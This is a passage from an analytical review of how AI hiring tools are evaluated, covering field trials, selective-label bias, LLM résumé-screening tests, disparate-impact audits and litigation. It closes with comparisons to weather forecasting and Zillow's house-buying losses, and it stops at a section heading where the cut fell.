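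Random assignment avoids part of the selective labels problem, because the researchers could count how many workers each process produced from similar applicants. For every 1,000 applications, the AI process produced 54 people who stayed for a month and the human process produced 46. If 300 of every 1,000 applicants would have stayed for a month, the AI process missed 246 of them and the human process missed 254. The difference is 8 whatever the true number is, so an employer can choose between the two processes without knowing it.

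About 78% of the applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI, and they had lower language and analytical test scores than those who chose a human. If the firm had given everyone this choice and compared the results in its ordinary records, it might have wrongly concluded that the AI was the worse interviewer, because the AI would have interviewed weaker applicants.

The firm's recruiters didn't expect this result. In a survey after the trial, 48% predicted that AI interviews would lower retention and 13% that they would raise it. For offers, 36% predicted a decrease and 15% an increase. These recruiters had conducted many interviews but had never seen a fair comparison with another way of interviewing.

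One month is still a short time. Jabarian and Henkel cite estimates that up to 60% of US call-centre workers leave each year, and similar figures for the Philippines, so many people who stayed for a month will have left soon afterwards. The productivity finding is reassuring evidence that recruiters were not filling more jobs with worse workers, but it does not show that productivity was equal, because a small decline is hard to detect. The jobs also suited the tool because they were similar to each other, the firm always needed more people, and the interviews followed a script and took 10 to 20 minutes.

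*Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) reports a trial that the researchers registered just before it began, which limits how far they could adjust the analysis to suit the results. They disclose that after the study Jabarian became Chief AI Economist at PSG Global Solutions, an unpaid advisory post, and renewed a five-year research partnership with the firm.

### Using one interview to check another

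Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments that followed applicants only as far as the final interview. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI system interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each of their skills and writes a report for the recruiter. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

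In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 of them completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided those 1,108 between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw the résumés and an automated résumé score, but only one saw the AI reports. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had picked them. Candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI report passed 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points.

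The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. The platform asked a random group to complete the AI interview before a recruiter looked at their application, while the rest went straight to a recruiter. Finalists from the AI group passed 20 percentage points more often, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The estimate is imprecise despite the large number of applicants because very few of them became finalists.

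The first experiment is better evidence that the reports contain useful information, because everyone in it had completed the AI interview. In the second, about 75% of the people invited never completed it, so the AI group's finalists may have been more motivated. LinkedIn data support this, since completing the interview predicted a new job better than passing it did. Five months later, 23% of those who had passed the interview listed a new job, compared with 21% of those who had completed it but failed and 16% of those who hadn't completed it.

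A high pass rate among finalists also doesn't show how many good candidates the process lost. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would pass the final interview, and 75% of applicants drop out regardless of ability. About 25 good candidates remain, which is plenty for an employer with five vacancies but too few for one with 50. The loss is more serious if the best applicants are the most likely to leave. According to Aka and colleagues, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found this in another trial. Requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to be put off. In the call-centre trial, only about 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. That interview replaced one that applicants would have had anyway, whereas micro1's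 was an extra step.

The final interview is also a proxy for job performance. The hiring managers knew the work well and didn't see the AI reports, so their verdict was a fair check on the recruiters' choices. But the AI interviewer and the human interviewer might both favor people who explain themselves fluently, and their verdicts would then match each other more often than they matched later performance. Aka and colleagues say they have no data on retention or productivity after hiring.

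The report may be most useful for the narrower task of checking whether people have the skills they claim. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill on their résumé for which the AI gave them its lowest rating, "Not Familiar". An independent expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether someone had shown any proficiency in a skill. The expert could check these judgements from the recordings, without waiting to see how the person did at work.

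### Records that cover only the people hired

A company that can't run a trial may look at its existing staff to see which résumé features are associated with success. This can lead it to the opposite of the correct conclusion, even if it records everyone's performance perfectly.

Suppose applicants have a 20% chance of succeeding in a job. A certain keyword on the résumé adds 10 percentage points to that chance, and a strong interview adds 40. Half of applicants have the keyword, half interview strongly, and the two are unrelated. The employer hires anyone who has at least one of them. With 400 applicants, there are 100 in each of these four groups:

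| | Has the keyword | Doesn't have the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong interview** | 70% would succeed; hired | 60% would succeed; hired |
| **Weak interview** | 30% would succeed; hired | 20% would succeed; rejected |

Among all 400 applicants, 50% of those with the keyword would succeed, compared with 40% of those without it, so the keyword is a good sign. But the employer has records only for the 300 people it hired. Of the 200 hires with the keyword, 100 (50%) succeed, and of the 100 without it, 60 (60%) succeed. In these records, the keyword therefore appears to lower the chance of success by 10 points.

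This effect, known as Berkson's paradox, happens because people without the keyword had to interview well to get the job, whereas half of those with it interviewed badly.

Acting on the result would make hiring worse. If the employer needed only 100 people, its best choice would be strong interviewees with the keyword, 70% of whom would succeed. An employer that had learned to avoid the keyword would instead choose strong interviewees without it, 60% of whom would succeed. The employer could find its mistake by comparing the success rates of people with and without the keyword who had interviewed equally well, but only if someone had recorded how well each person interviewed.

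### Keywords and insurance sales

*Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026) reports a negative result of this kind from a large American insurance company. Shafiq works for AI Synapse, which operates as NODES and supplied the software that scored the company's candidates. The study links the résumés of 10,765 sales agents the company hired between 2022 and 2025 to whether they reached a sales threshold. Among agents who reached it, 90% did so within 122 days. The sales threshold is an unusually good outcome measure for research on hiring, because it comes from sales records rather than anyone's opinion and is available within months.

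Shafiq tested 3,597 résumé keywords. None predicted reaching the threshold after correction for the number of tests, and 30 were significantly associated with missing it. Broader categories showed the same pattern. Of agents with insurance experience, 28.0% reached the threshold, compared with 33.7% of those without. Of agents with a licence, 24.9% reached it, compared with 33.1% of those without one.

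The strict significance test makes the lack of positive keywords less surprising. With 3,597 tests, about 180 would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so Shafiq required a *p*-value below 0.05 / 3,597, or about 0.000014. Many keywords appeared on too few résumés to meet that standard. The strongest positive keyword among reasonably common ones was "Weddings", which 74 agents listed. Of these, 47.3% reached the threshold, compared with 32.6% of the other agents, but this 15-point gap didn't meet the standard either.

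The many negative keywords may also reflect a single pattern, in which agents who list more skills sell less. Agents with at most ten skills on their profile reached the threshold 36.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% of those with more than 50. People who list any given skill tend to list many others, so if long lists go with poor sales for any reason, most individual keywords will too. Shafiq acknowledges that the software may have extracted more skills from recent applications, and recent applicants had had less time to sell.

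Neither of these points explains the results for insurance experience and licences, which rest on much larger groups, but selection could. If managers hired people without insurance experience only when they were impressive in some other way, these agents would do better than experienced ones even if experience helped. Shafiq found a gap of about six percentage points, smaller than the ten-point reversal in the invented example.

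Shafiq argues that requiring insurance experience would have excluded 2,863 agents who later reached the threshold and brought in $17.7 million in annual premium credit, the company's main measure of sales. The requirement would also have excluded a larger number of agents who didn't reach the threshold. The company would presumably have replaced both groups with other experienced applicants, whose results nobody can know.

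Shafiq makes another comparison with the same weakness, using 677 agents who had none of the usual keywords but scored at least 75 out of 100 on the NODES assessment. Shafiq argues that a standard keyword screen would have rejected them, yet 33.7% of them reached the threshold. But this company did hire them, so something about them had already persuaded a manager. The rate for all agents was about 32.5%, and a difference of about one percentage point in a group of 677 could easily be due to chance.

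The study also leaves out agents who had been there for less than 122 days, unless they had already reached the threshold. Someone who joined 60 days before the data ended can therefore appear only as a success. This rule could make the newest agents look better than they were, but it excluded only 403 people, so it can't have changed the overall results much.

Insurance experience may really be a bad sign at this company. Perhaps experienced agents who apply for these jobs are often people who struggled elsewhere. Shafiq found the negative association separately among agents hired in 2023 and in 2025, which makes it less likely that a change over time caused it. But splitting the agents by year doesn't remove selection, since managers chose whom to hire every year. To separate the explanations, the company would have to hire some people without looking at their experience, or compare agents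 whom managers had rated similarly in interviews.

The vendor has an interest in showing that keywords fail, because it sells an alternative. The best predictor in the study, though, was another company's personality test, the Predictive Index, with an AUC of 0.647, compared with 0.558 for keywords. But only 229 of the agents who took that test had worked there long enough to be evaluated. They worked where managers had chosen to use the test, and all of them had already passed the hiring process.

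### Interviewing people to learn about them

Records of past hires are least informative about the kinds of people the company rarely chose. A hiring algorithm can fill this gap by selecting some of those people to find out how they do, which researchers call exploration. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested the idea on applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their algorithms decide whom to interview, and the outcome is whether the applicant receives and accepts a job offer.

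They compared two algorithms. The first uses supervised learning on past applicants and picks the people with the highest predicted chance of getting the job. The second picks the people with the highest plausible chance, so it favours applicants whose chances are more uncertain. Both algorithms add the results of their choices to their data and update their predictions, but only the second takes into account, when choosing, that an interview can provide useful new data.

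Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 economics graduates and hired 30% of them. It has interviewed only 20 philosophy graduates and hired five, or 25%. The supervised algorithm would select economists. The exploring algorithm might add two standard errors to each estimate, which gives about 33% for the economists and 44% for the philosophers, so it would select more philosophers for interviews. If the company keeps hiring 25% of them, their upper estimate will have dropped to 32% by the 150th interview, and the algorithm will go back to selecting economists. If the rate turns out to be 40%, the company has found a group of good candidates it would otherwise have kept overlooking.

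This is more efficient than accepting people at random, because the algorithm interviews the applicants it can learn the most from. But an algorithm that follows this rule exactly never picks applicants it confidently rates as poor, so an auditor would still need a few random interviews.

The results for the two algorithms and the company's own recruiters were as follows.

| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees who got the job | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
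|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms picked people who were much more likely to get the job than the recruiters' picks, and both chose more women. The supervised algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it, although its designers hadn't given it any target for diversity. The exploring algorithm would have produced about 270 hires from 1,000 interviews, fewer than the supervised algorithm's 320 but far more than the recruiters' 100.

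The company didn't use either algorithm. Li and colleagues simulated the algorithms' choices on past applications, so they had to estimate what would have happened to applicants whom the algorithms picked but the company never interviewed. The algorithms could also learn only from people the company had interviewed, which made the simulated exploration more limited than real exploration would be.

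Li and colleagues approached the missing outcomes in three ways. They first looked only at applicants the company had interviewed. Among them, those the algorithms rated highly were much more likely to get the job, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with the outcome, or a slightly negative one. This comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, but the keyword example shows why it isn't enough. Recruiters may have interviewed applicants with unpromising résumés because they noticed something else good about them, which would make the recruiters' usual preferences look less useful than they were.

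They then reweighted the interviewed applicants to represent all applicants, which produced the percentages in the table. This works if recruiters had no useful information that the researchers lack. That assumption is more believable here than in most hiring studies, because the recruiters were reading résumés and hadn't met the applicants. The estimate for the exploring algorithm is probably less reliable, because that algorithm seeks out applicants unlike those the company usually interviewed, and there are fewer real outcomes to represent them.

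Finally, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the people who got past a strict recruiter should have done better than those who got past a lenient one, but they didn't. The researchers also examined borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Those whom the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to get the job, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This evidence depends least on assumptions about what recruiters knew, but it covers only borderline applicants.

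The algorithms outperformed the recruiters by all three methods, which have different weaknesses. But whether a candidate gets the job is itself a judgement by the company's interviewers and hiring managers. A recruiter whose choices led to a job only 10% of the time was bad at predicting those colleagues' decisions, but not necessarily bad at recognising good workers. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a recruiter at an elite firm favoured a candidate for playing squash. If interviewers shared that preference, an algorithm that predicted their decisions perfectly would also favour squash players.

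Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of people the company hired. The algorithms' scores appeared to be more closely related to both than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters, which makes it less likely that the algorithms were just learning the interviewers' tastes. Li and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive, and it covers only people who had passed the interviews. In addition, the managers who decide ratings and promotions may share some of the interviewers' preferences.

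### Managers who override a test score

Letting managers override a hiring algorithm in unusual cases may not improve on its choices. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who could override an algorithmic job test. According to Aka and colleagues, the study found that managers who did so hired people who stayed in the job for less time than the people the test would have selected. Similarly, in bail decisions, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did.

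The outcome here is length of employment, which is known only after hiring and doesn't depend on the manager's opinion at the interview. It matters a lot in jobs with high turnover, since the employer has to recruit and train a replacement for everyone who leaves. But a result about tenure doesn't support Shafiq's broader summary that removing managers' discretion improves the quality of hires. A manager could reasonably prefer someone who will sell twice as much but leave after a year to someone who will stay for two. To judge that choice, we would need to know each person's output as well as their leaving date.

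## Hiring tools tested without outcome data

Outsiders such as regulators and rejected applicants usually can't see how an employer's new hires turned out, and they rarely have records of even how long those hires stayed. But they can test a hiring tool with invented applicants, count whom it selects, or go to court for its records.

### Résumés with a known answer

If two résumés are identical except that one lists an extra qualification the job calls for, a recruiter should prefer that one. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* to test nine language models from 2024 and 2025 that employers could use without adapting them.

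The researchers collected 186 job descriptions from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a model then wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They created weaker applicants by removing one, two or three required qualifications from the résumé, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. The model under test was given two résumés in random order and could pick one or decline to choose.

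Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the stronger applicant in 90% of pairs that differed by one qualification and 99% of pairs that differed by three. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 47% and 82% of pairs, respectively.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 47%, lower than a coin toss would on average, but most of its failures were refusals to choose. On software engineering jobs, it picked the stronger applicant in 72% of pairs, declined in 26% and picked the weaker one in 2%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, these figures were 74%, 12% and 14%. The smaller model scored higher but picked the weaker applicant seven times as often. If an employer settled the undecided pairs by tossing a coin, it would choose the stronger applicant 85% of the time with the larger model and 80% with the smaller one.

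Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording, and added names or awards that signalled each applicant's race (Black or white) and gender. The right response was to decline to choose between them. On software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18% of the time. When the résumés signalled race and gender explicitly, the models wrongly preferred white men at a rate of 14%, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

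The right answers in these tests come from the job description, so a tool is marked correct when it favors candidates with a listed qualification, even if that qualification doesn't affect how well they do the job. For example, a tool that always favored candidates with insurance experience would pass the résumé test whether or not experience helped people sell insurance. Shafiq's sales records did not settle whether it does.

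Real applicants also rarely differ so neatly. One may know a required programming language while the other has managed a larger team, and the method provides no right answer for such a pair. Castleman and colleagues call good results necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring. The models' scores fell by an average of nine percentage points on anonymised real résumés from Reddit, so the main results probably overstate the models' performance.

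### One applicant, several ways of asking

A model's judgement of a résumé also depends on the kind of answer an employer asks for. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each job had a baseline résumé and 14 variants, covering every way of removing up to three requirements or adding up to three preferred qualifications. The researchers asked for six kinds of answer: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two applicants and a ranking of four.

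Yes-or-no answers often missed large differences between résumés. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72. Removing three of the job's requirements from the résumé lowered the score to 59.5, and adding three extra qualifications raised it to 81.2. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. Its checklists were little better, and across all the jobs it identified only 26% of the missing requirements, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

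The meaning of a given score also depends on the model. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that changed models but kept its cutoff could unintentionally change whom it shortlisted.

All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. Auditors can check for this fault even if they don't know which applicant is better. If a model chooses Ana over Ben in one order and Ben over Ana in the other, at least one answer must be wrong. Swapping the order takes seconds and works on real applications, although a model that makes the same mistake in both orders will pass.

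The "known" ranking in these tests depends partly on human judgement. Fifteen experts reviewed the jobs and résumé pairs, with an average agreement score of 81%. Roy and colleagues exclude later hiring outcomes, so their results describe how models read résumés but not whom the models would help an employer hire.

### Counting who gets through

Another kind of audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 24 of 100 women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 24 / 30 = 0.8. Under a long-standing American guideline, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages the group.

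New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, relies on this measure. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must get an independent audit of it each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that the tool picks good workers.

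A tool that ignored the résumés and chose at random could therefore do very well. If it shortlisted 1,000 people from 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the ratio would almost certainly be above 0.8 and probably close to 1. On Castleman and colleagues' résumé pairs, choosing at random would also favour each group equally, but it would pick the stronger applicant only half the time.

The same lottery can look biased when the numbers are small. If it filled ten places from 20 men and 20 women, only an even split would give a ratio of at least 0.8, since a split of six to four gives 0.67. An even split happens in 28% of such lotteries.

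A tool can also select two groups at equal rates but work for only one of them. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and 30 of each would succeed in the job. A tool shortlists the 30 men who would succeed but picks 30 women at random, of whom about nine would succeed. The impact ratio is 1, although about 21 capable women lose their places to women who would fail. Conversely, an accurate tool may have a low ratio if a smaller share of one group's applicants hold a licence that the job legally requires.

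Even this limited check depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one.

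According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. Applicants at those companies often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department recorded complaints inconsistently but has agreed to most of the recommendations.

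This supports a version of the detection claim, since the violations were hardest to find where employers had published the least. But the violations concern disclosure and auditing, so the count doesn't show how many of the companies' tools were biased or inaccurate.

### What disputes bring to light

Amazon abandoned a résumé-rating tool after its own staff found that it favoured men for technical jobs. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported this in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), based on interviews with people familiar with the project. Amazon began developing the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on résumés from the previous ten years, most of which came from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The company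 had recognised the bias by 2015.

Engineers removed the effect of those terms but couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Sources told Reuters that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The staff could see this bias without knowing how any rejected woman would have performed, because a word like "women's" shouldn't lower anyone's rating. People inside a company can therefore sometimes find, within a year or so, a fault that outcome records would never show. People outside the company learned about the bias from the press in 2018.

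Rejected applicants can try to obtain such information through a lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He argues that the software's AI features disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and told The Spokesman-Review (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*) that its tools look only at job qualifications and that employers make the decisions. Having employers decide may offer little protection, given how closely people followed biased recommendations in the University of Washington experiment.

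No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that harm a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. She let the plaintiffs notify applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The legal standard at that stage is close to plausibility. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

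In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to continue (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). HR Dive reports that she also allowed a disability claim but dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim. The plaintiffs then asked her to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Hoff (2026) in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*.

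Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the people who joined. Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. If Workday is right about the data, then more than three years into the case, nobody can use them to calculate an impact ratio by age. The judge plans to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

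Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That would be useful evidence if the two sets of employers were alike and a large sample of applicants had applied to both. But people who say almost every employer rejected them can't show much difference between the two sets. Their rejections are also weak evidence against Workday, because if each application has a 3% chance of leading to an interview, about one in 20 people who apply for 100 jobs will get no interviews even when the process is fair.

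### How well the older methods work

Any AI hiring tool has to compete with interviews and tests, which psychologists have studied for about a century. Psychologists usually measure predictive validity by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For years the standard figures came from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of those figures were too high.

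| Method | Estimate in 1998 | Estimate in 2022 | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants performs better (2022 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column converts each correlation into the probability of identifying the better of two random applicants, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers grade the answers by the same rules, that probability is only 64%. Claude Sonnet 4's 90% on résumé pairs doesn't show that it's a better judge, because those pairs differed in something written on the page, while much of what determines job performance isn't on a résumé.

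Most of the disagreement between the two sets of estimates is about people whom nobody hired. Performance records cover only employees, and if an employer hired people with high test scores, those employees' scores will be closer together than the applicants' were. This range restriction usually makes the test look less useful than it is. The standard correction for hiring based directly on the test is

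R = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, R is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, R is 0.36. If u is only 1.1, R is 0.27.

Researchers often don't know u, the ratio of the spread of test scores among the employees studied to the spread among applicants. Some studies test applicants and follow those who get the job, but most test existing employees who were hired in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had taken values of u from the first kind of study and wrongly applied them to the second, where scores are usually much less restricted. They recommended leaving results from the second kind uncorrected unless there is good information about u. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that restriction among existing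 employees can still be substantial, so not correcting for it may make a test look worse than it is.

Employees' scores on a new test vary less than applicants' scores, by an amount that depends on how strongly the test correlates with the method used to hire them. Suppose an employer hired people by interview, and their interview scores vary half as much as those of all applicants. If the correlation between the interview and the new test is 0.3, the employees' test scores will vary only about 3% less than applicants' scores. If it is 0.8, they will vary 28% less. Each side could therefore be right about different employers.

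Most of these studies used supervisors' ratings to measure performance. Supervisors often disagree, so researchers also raise the estimates to allow for noise in the ratings, but this doesn't correct for a preference that supervisors share. The human methods have a long record of validation, but it relies on proxies and selective labels too. Corrections for range restriction assume that the pattern among employees extends to people the employer rejected.

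### Which claims each test permits

Zhao and Wei order evaluations of recruitment systems, from narrow to broad, by what the evaluator examined: a single extracted fact, the match between one applicant and one job, a ranked list, a whole case, or an outcome such as retention. A broader claim needs new evidence, even if the tool has scored well on several narrower tests. For example, a tool could favor every qualification in a job description, give the same answers regardless of presentation order, and have an impact ratio of 1, yet an employer using it might hire no better workers than before.

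| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed résumé pairs | The tool notices qualifications that the job description lists | Whether those qualifications matter in the job |
| Swapping the order of résumés | The tool's choice doesn't depend on the order | Whether the choice is right |
| Impact ratio | The tool selected the groups at similar rates | Whether it selected the right people from any group |
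| Inspection by the developer | The tool doesn't use the unfair patterns that staff looked for | Patterns they didn't look for, and job performance |
| Validity study of employees | Scores are related to later ratings or output among people hired | Rejected applicants, unless the correction's assumptions hold |
| Randomised field trial | One hiring process produced better results than another, up to the last outcome measured | Later outcomes, and which rejected applicants would have succeeded |

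## Deployed systems whose outcomes were later measured

Employers and auditors often have to test hiring tools without seeing how applicants turn out. In other fields, someone eventually compares the outcomes with the system's predictions. Five such systems forecast the weather, value houses, warn of sepsis, warn of school dropout and select patients for extra care. Their outcomes took between a few hours and about five years to appear, but this delay explains only part of how long their faults lasted.

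### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long made forecasts by solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere. In February 2025 it also began to issue forecasts from the AIFS, a machine-learning system trained on past weather. A one-day forecast can be checked against measurements from weather stations and balloons the next day, and a 15-day forecast 15 days later. According to *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ECMWF monitors accuracy continually, publishes the results and presents an annual summary to a committee of its member states.

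Haiden and Chevallier found in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AIFS's errors were usually 5–15% smaller than the physics-based system's. Its rain forecasts gained half a day to a day of lead time, so a five-day forecast was about as good as a physics-based forecast for four to four and a half days. They also found that the AIFS underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones. Users therefore knew about one of the new system's main faults within about a year of its launch.

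Outside researchers can check these forecasts too, and their findings don't always agree with ECMWF's. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind-speed forecasts with measurements at 9,246 stations worldwide from July to November 2025. The physics-based forecasts were substantially better than the AI forecasts at every range from one to 15 days. ECMWF's committee had concluded that the AIFS was better at wind speed, especially over Europe.

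Both findings could be right. The physics-based system calculates the weather at points about 9 km apart, compared with about 30 km for the AIFS, so it can represent hills and coasts in more detail. The committee noted that the AIFS had its largest advantage in wind speed over flat land. When Kocsis and Baran corrected both sets of forecasts for their past errors, the gap between them shrank a lot, as expected if local terrain caused much of the gap.

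The measured improvement also depends on the choice of ground truth. *AICON* (2026), a paper on another machine-learning weather model, reports a much larger improvement over the physics-based version when forecasts are compared against the model's own analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere, than against direct observations. Comparing with observations requires estimating values between the model's levels, which adds error, and AICON has far fewer levels than the physics-based version.

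For hurricanes, the US National Hurricane Center measures error in a way that allows for difficulty. Every six hours its forecasters predict where a storm will be, and how strong, up to five days ahead. As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*, staff work out each storm's actual path after the season and calculate

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, official 12-hour position forecasts were off by an average of 20 nautical miles and had a skill of 52%, so the baseline's error was about 42 nautical miles. Both errors fall in a season of easy storms, so a drop in forecast error that comes only from easier storms doesn't count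 as skill.

The center first used AI models in its operations that season. Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts of storm position from 12 to 72 hours ahead. It still outperformed all other publicly available models as of 6 September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). By then the center had added it to some of the model blends its forecasters consult, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

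Some outputs were unreliable even though they could be checked quickly. ECMWF's AI model predicted the position of hurricanes in 2025 better than its physics-based model, but showed "basically" no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A hurricane's position and strength become known at the same time, so the delay before checking can't explain the difference. Forecasters did learn from the quick checks which of the model's outputs to ignore.

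The center's forecasts get worse further ahead mainly because small errors grow as a storm moves, not because forecasters wait longer to check them. The average error was 162 nautical miles at five days, eight times the error at 12 hours. Over about two decades, errors fell by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead and by 60–70% for those four or five days ahead, so waiting a few extra days for feedback evidently did little to slow progress.

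### Zillow's house purchases

In 2018 the American property website Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow set each offer using a software estimate of what the house would sell for several months later. It could check the estimate against the actual price once the house was resold.

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. According to its results for the third quarter of that year, it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It also reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

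Waiting a few months for resale prices was expensive because Zillow kept buying houses. It bought about three for every one it sold that quarter, so most of the new purchases had no resale price when the company discovered the problem. The $304 million was partly a forecast, since it depended on what the unsold houses would sell for. Zillow used early evidence to stop the fault before the remaining sales could confirm it.

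A company in this business can lose money even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose it makes offers on 100 houses, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, it buys 30 houses for too much and ten for too little. It overpays by an average of $10,000 per house bought. Testing the estimates on all 100 houses would show no average error.

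This selection has the opposite effect from selection in hiring. The company buys the houses it overvalues, so it soon discovers those mistakes. It can often check its low offers too, because the owner usually sells to someone else and in many places the sale price is public.

Zillow's losses depended on both the software's accuracy and managers' decisions about how fast to buy houses and how much room to leave for error. If a company plans to make $10,000 on a $300,000 house, an estimate that is 5% too high turns the profit into a $5,000 loss. Estimates accurate enough for a website that shows people roughly what their houses are worth may be too inaccurate for buying those houses.

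### The Epic sepsis model

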